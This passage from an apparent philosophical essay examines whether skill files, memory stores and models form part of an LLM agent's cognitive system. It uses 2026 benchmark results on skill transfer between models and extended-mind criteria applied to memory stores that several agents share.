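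But a model generally does better with files made for it. GPT-5.2 passed 65.0% of tasks with the skills from Claude and 69.8% with its own. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for coding agents, which did better with another model's memories than with none, and best with their own. The clearest figures come from *SkillRevise* (2026), which gave four models either a skill produced by GPT-5.5 or one revised for that model. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the gain from the borrowed skill divided by the gain from the model's own.

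| Model | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Own skill | Share of the gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 57 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 57 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6 of 57 | 11 | 26 | 25% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 16 of 57 | 19 | 33 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 had completed all 57 tasks, so the borrowed skills had already worked for at least one model. They still helped Kimi much less than its own skills did. *SkillRevise* suggests that the results depend on how well a model follows the skill's conventions for using tools and checking its work.

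These comparisons quantify Sterelny's dimension. The gain that transfers is what any competent model can get from the file, and the rest comes from the file's fit with one model. By that measure the skills are partly generic and partly individualised, in proportions that vary with the replacement model. Common measures of transfer can hide this split. *SkillAdam* (2026) moved skills from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and found that 81.3% of the original performance remained on average, but this figure includes whatever GPT-5.4-mini could do without any skill.

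A skill can also be so detailed that it hardly matters which model follows it. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 98.5% of household tasks with a library of skills made from GPT-4o's runs, while GPT-4o itself had reached 96.3%. The small model succeeds on these tasks because of the library.

At the other extreme, *SkillSmith* (2026) kept the agent's framework and one skill fixed and swapped only the model. The scores below are for WorkBench, a set of office tasks, and AppWorld-Normal, where agents operate simulated apps.

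| Model | WorkBench, no skill | WorkBench, with skill | AppWorld, no skill | AppWorld, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the skill's source | 51.1% | 89.0% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.6-30B-A3B | 29.4% | 60.2% | 3.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 81.7% | 17.9% | 66.1% |

On AppWorld, scores differ by up to 55 points between models using the same skill. On WorkBench, Gemma scores 22.8 points higher than the first Qwen model without the skill, but 7.3 points lower when both models have it. Which model is better suited to office work therefore depends on the files that come with it.

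A component can also fit poorly with the role an agent uses it in. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a skill for handling PDF files, developed for one professional role, lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points when an agent used it in another. It also found that skills drawn from several models' experience reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills drawn from a single model's. So a skill file that isn't tailored to one model may be better than one that is, which counts against treating individualisation as a sign of quality.

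### What stays the same

When an engineer installs a new model and keeps all the files, people will probably go on calling it the same agent. Perrier and Bennett define an agent's identity in a way that agrees with them. They describe the scaffold's state by its context window, its memory, its policy flags (switches for rules) and the documents it has retrieved. The model isn't on the list, though a change of model can show up indirectly, through a different set of tokens or a different size of window. An identity consists of $k$ ingredients, such as a name or a rule, and $F(s)$ is the set of ingredients active in state $s$. The distance between two states is

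$$d(s,s') = \frac{|F(s) \mathbin{\triangle} F(s')|}{k}$$

where $\triangle$ picks out the ingredients that are active in one state but not the other. Suppose the invoice agent's identity has four ingredients, all in its context window: its name, its employer, the rule about euros and the rule about approval. Replacing the model leaves the distance at 0, while deleting the approval rule makes it 0.25. By this measure, losing one sentence changes the agent more than getting a new model does.

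One of their other measures can detect the exchange. *Consistency* is the share of pairs of answers that agree when somebody asks the same question repeatedly under the same configuration. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer five times, and each always agrees with itself but never with the other. There are 45 pairs and 20 of them agree, so consistency falls from 1 to

$$\frac{20}{45} \approx 0.44$$

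Keeping the files therefore preserves the agent's records but not necessarily its behavior. Models differ in how readily they follow text that conflicts with their weights, so the line about euros might influence the new model less than it did the old one. If such sentences are beliefs because of how the system uses them, a new model could change what the agent believes even if its memory files stay the same.

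Identifying the agent with its files is also a problem because an engineer can copy them into two scaffolds with different models. The result is two agents that can accumulate different notes, yet each has an equal claim to be the original. Identifying the agent with its weights is worse, since a provider may serve thousands of customers with one model, and all their agents would then count as one.

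Pöyhönen's criterion selects the parts that explain an outcome, so it gives clear results when we ask about a particular one. If the agent's totals are worse on Tuesday than on Monday and only the model has changed, the model explains the drop. The criterion doesn't determine whether the agent is still the same system after the change, because it isn't a theory of what makes something the same over time.

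### One store, many agents

Agents often share parts. A purchasing agent and an invoice agent may use the same model and the same file of supplier notes. If someone enters the wrong currency in that file, both agents get the currency wrong, so by the contrastive test the file is part of the system that explains each mistake. The test allows systems to overlap, but other criteria allow this less readily.

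| Criterion | Can one store belong to several agents' systems? |
|---|---|
| Differential influence (Pöyhönen) | Yes, wherever it explains an outcome |
| Otto's conditions (Clark and Chalmers) | Yes, but entries by other agents fail the condition of past endorsement |
| Mutual manipulability (Kaplan) | Yes, if each agent's work also changes the store's activity |
| Matched interlevel experiments (Craver and colleagues) | Yes, with separate experiments for each agent |
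| No De-Coupling (Baumgartner and Casini) | Yes, if its activity falls within each agent's performance |
| Steep drop in information flow (Hutchins) | Yes for systems inside one another, but a line between two agents leaves the store on one side |
| Markov blankets | Yes, as part of the boundary of each |
| Co-contribution (Rupert) | Yes, if it works with the other mechanisms of each agent |
| Ownership (Rowlands) | Only if several agents can own the same state |
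| Individualised, single-user resources (Sterelny) | Sharing counts against it |
| Dimensions of integration (Heersmink) | Yes, though sharing may reduce individualisation |
| Search for agents (Kenton and colleagues) | The store is neither a decision nor a utility, so the procedure doesn't assign it |

Mutual manipulability has the awkward consequence that two agents writing to the same store can each count as a component of the other. Suppose the purchasing agent adds a note about a supplier, and this changes the invoice agent's answer. When the invoice agent gets a different task, it writes a different note, which changes what the purchasing agent does next. Changing either agent's activity affects the other's, so both pass the test. Sterelny raises a similar problem about actors, who rely on one another to get through a play. If everything an actor relied on were part of his mind, the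 actors would have to be parts of one another. Sterelny thinks this shows that such support mostly lies outside the individual's cognitive system. Matched interlevel experiments avoid some of these cases, because the second agent would have to act between the first one's input and its output.

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* doesn't allow two agents to share a utility, so it would merge these two into one if their decisions both responded to the same utility, such as the company's total spending. That may be right for two programs with a single purpose, but it would surprise an engineer who had installed them separately.

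The purchasing agent can influence the invoice agent through the supplier notes they share, but not through the model they share, because calls don't change the model's weights. Shared memory also requires agents to coordinate, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that no memory designed for a single agent currently handles that coordination well.

Sharing a component can also hide what it contributes. If forty agents use the same model and differ only in their files, comparing them doesn't show what the model contributes. But if the provider updates the model and all forty start misreading dates on the same morning, differences among their files can't explain the errors.
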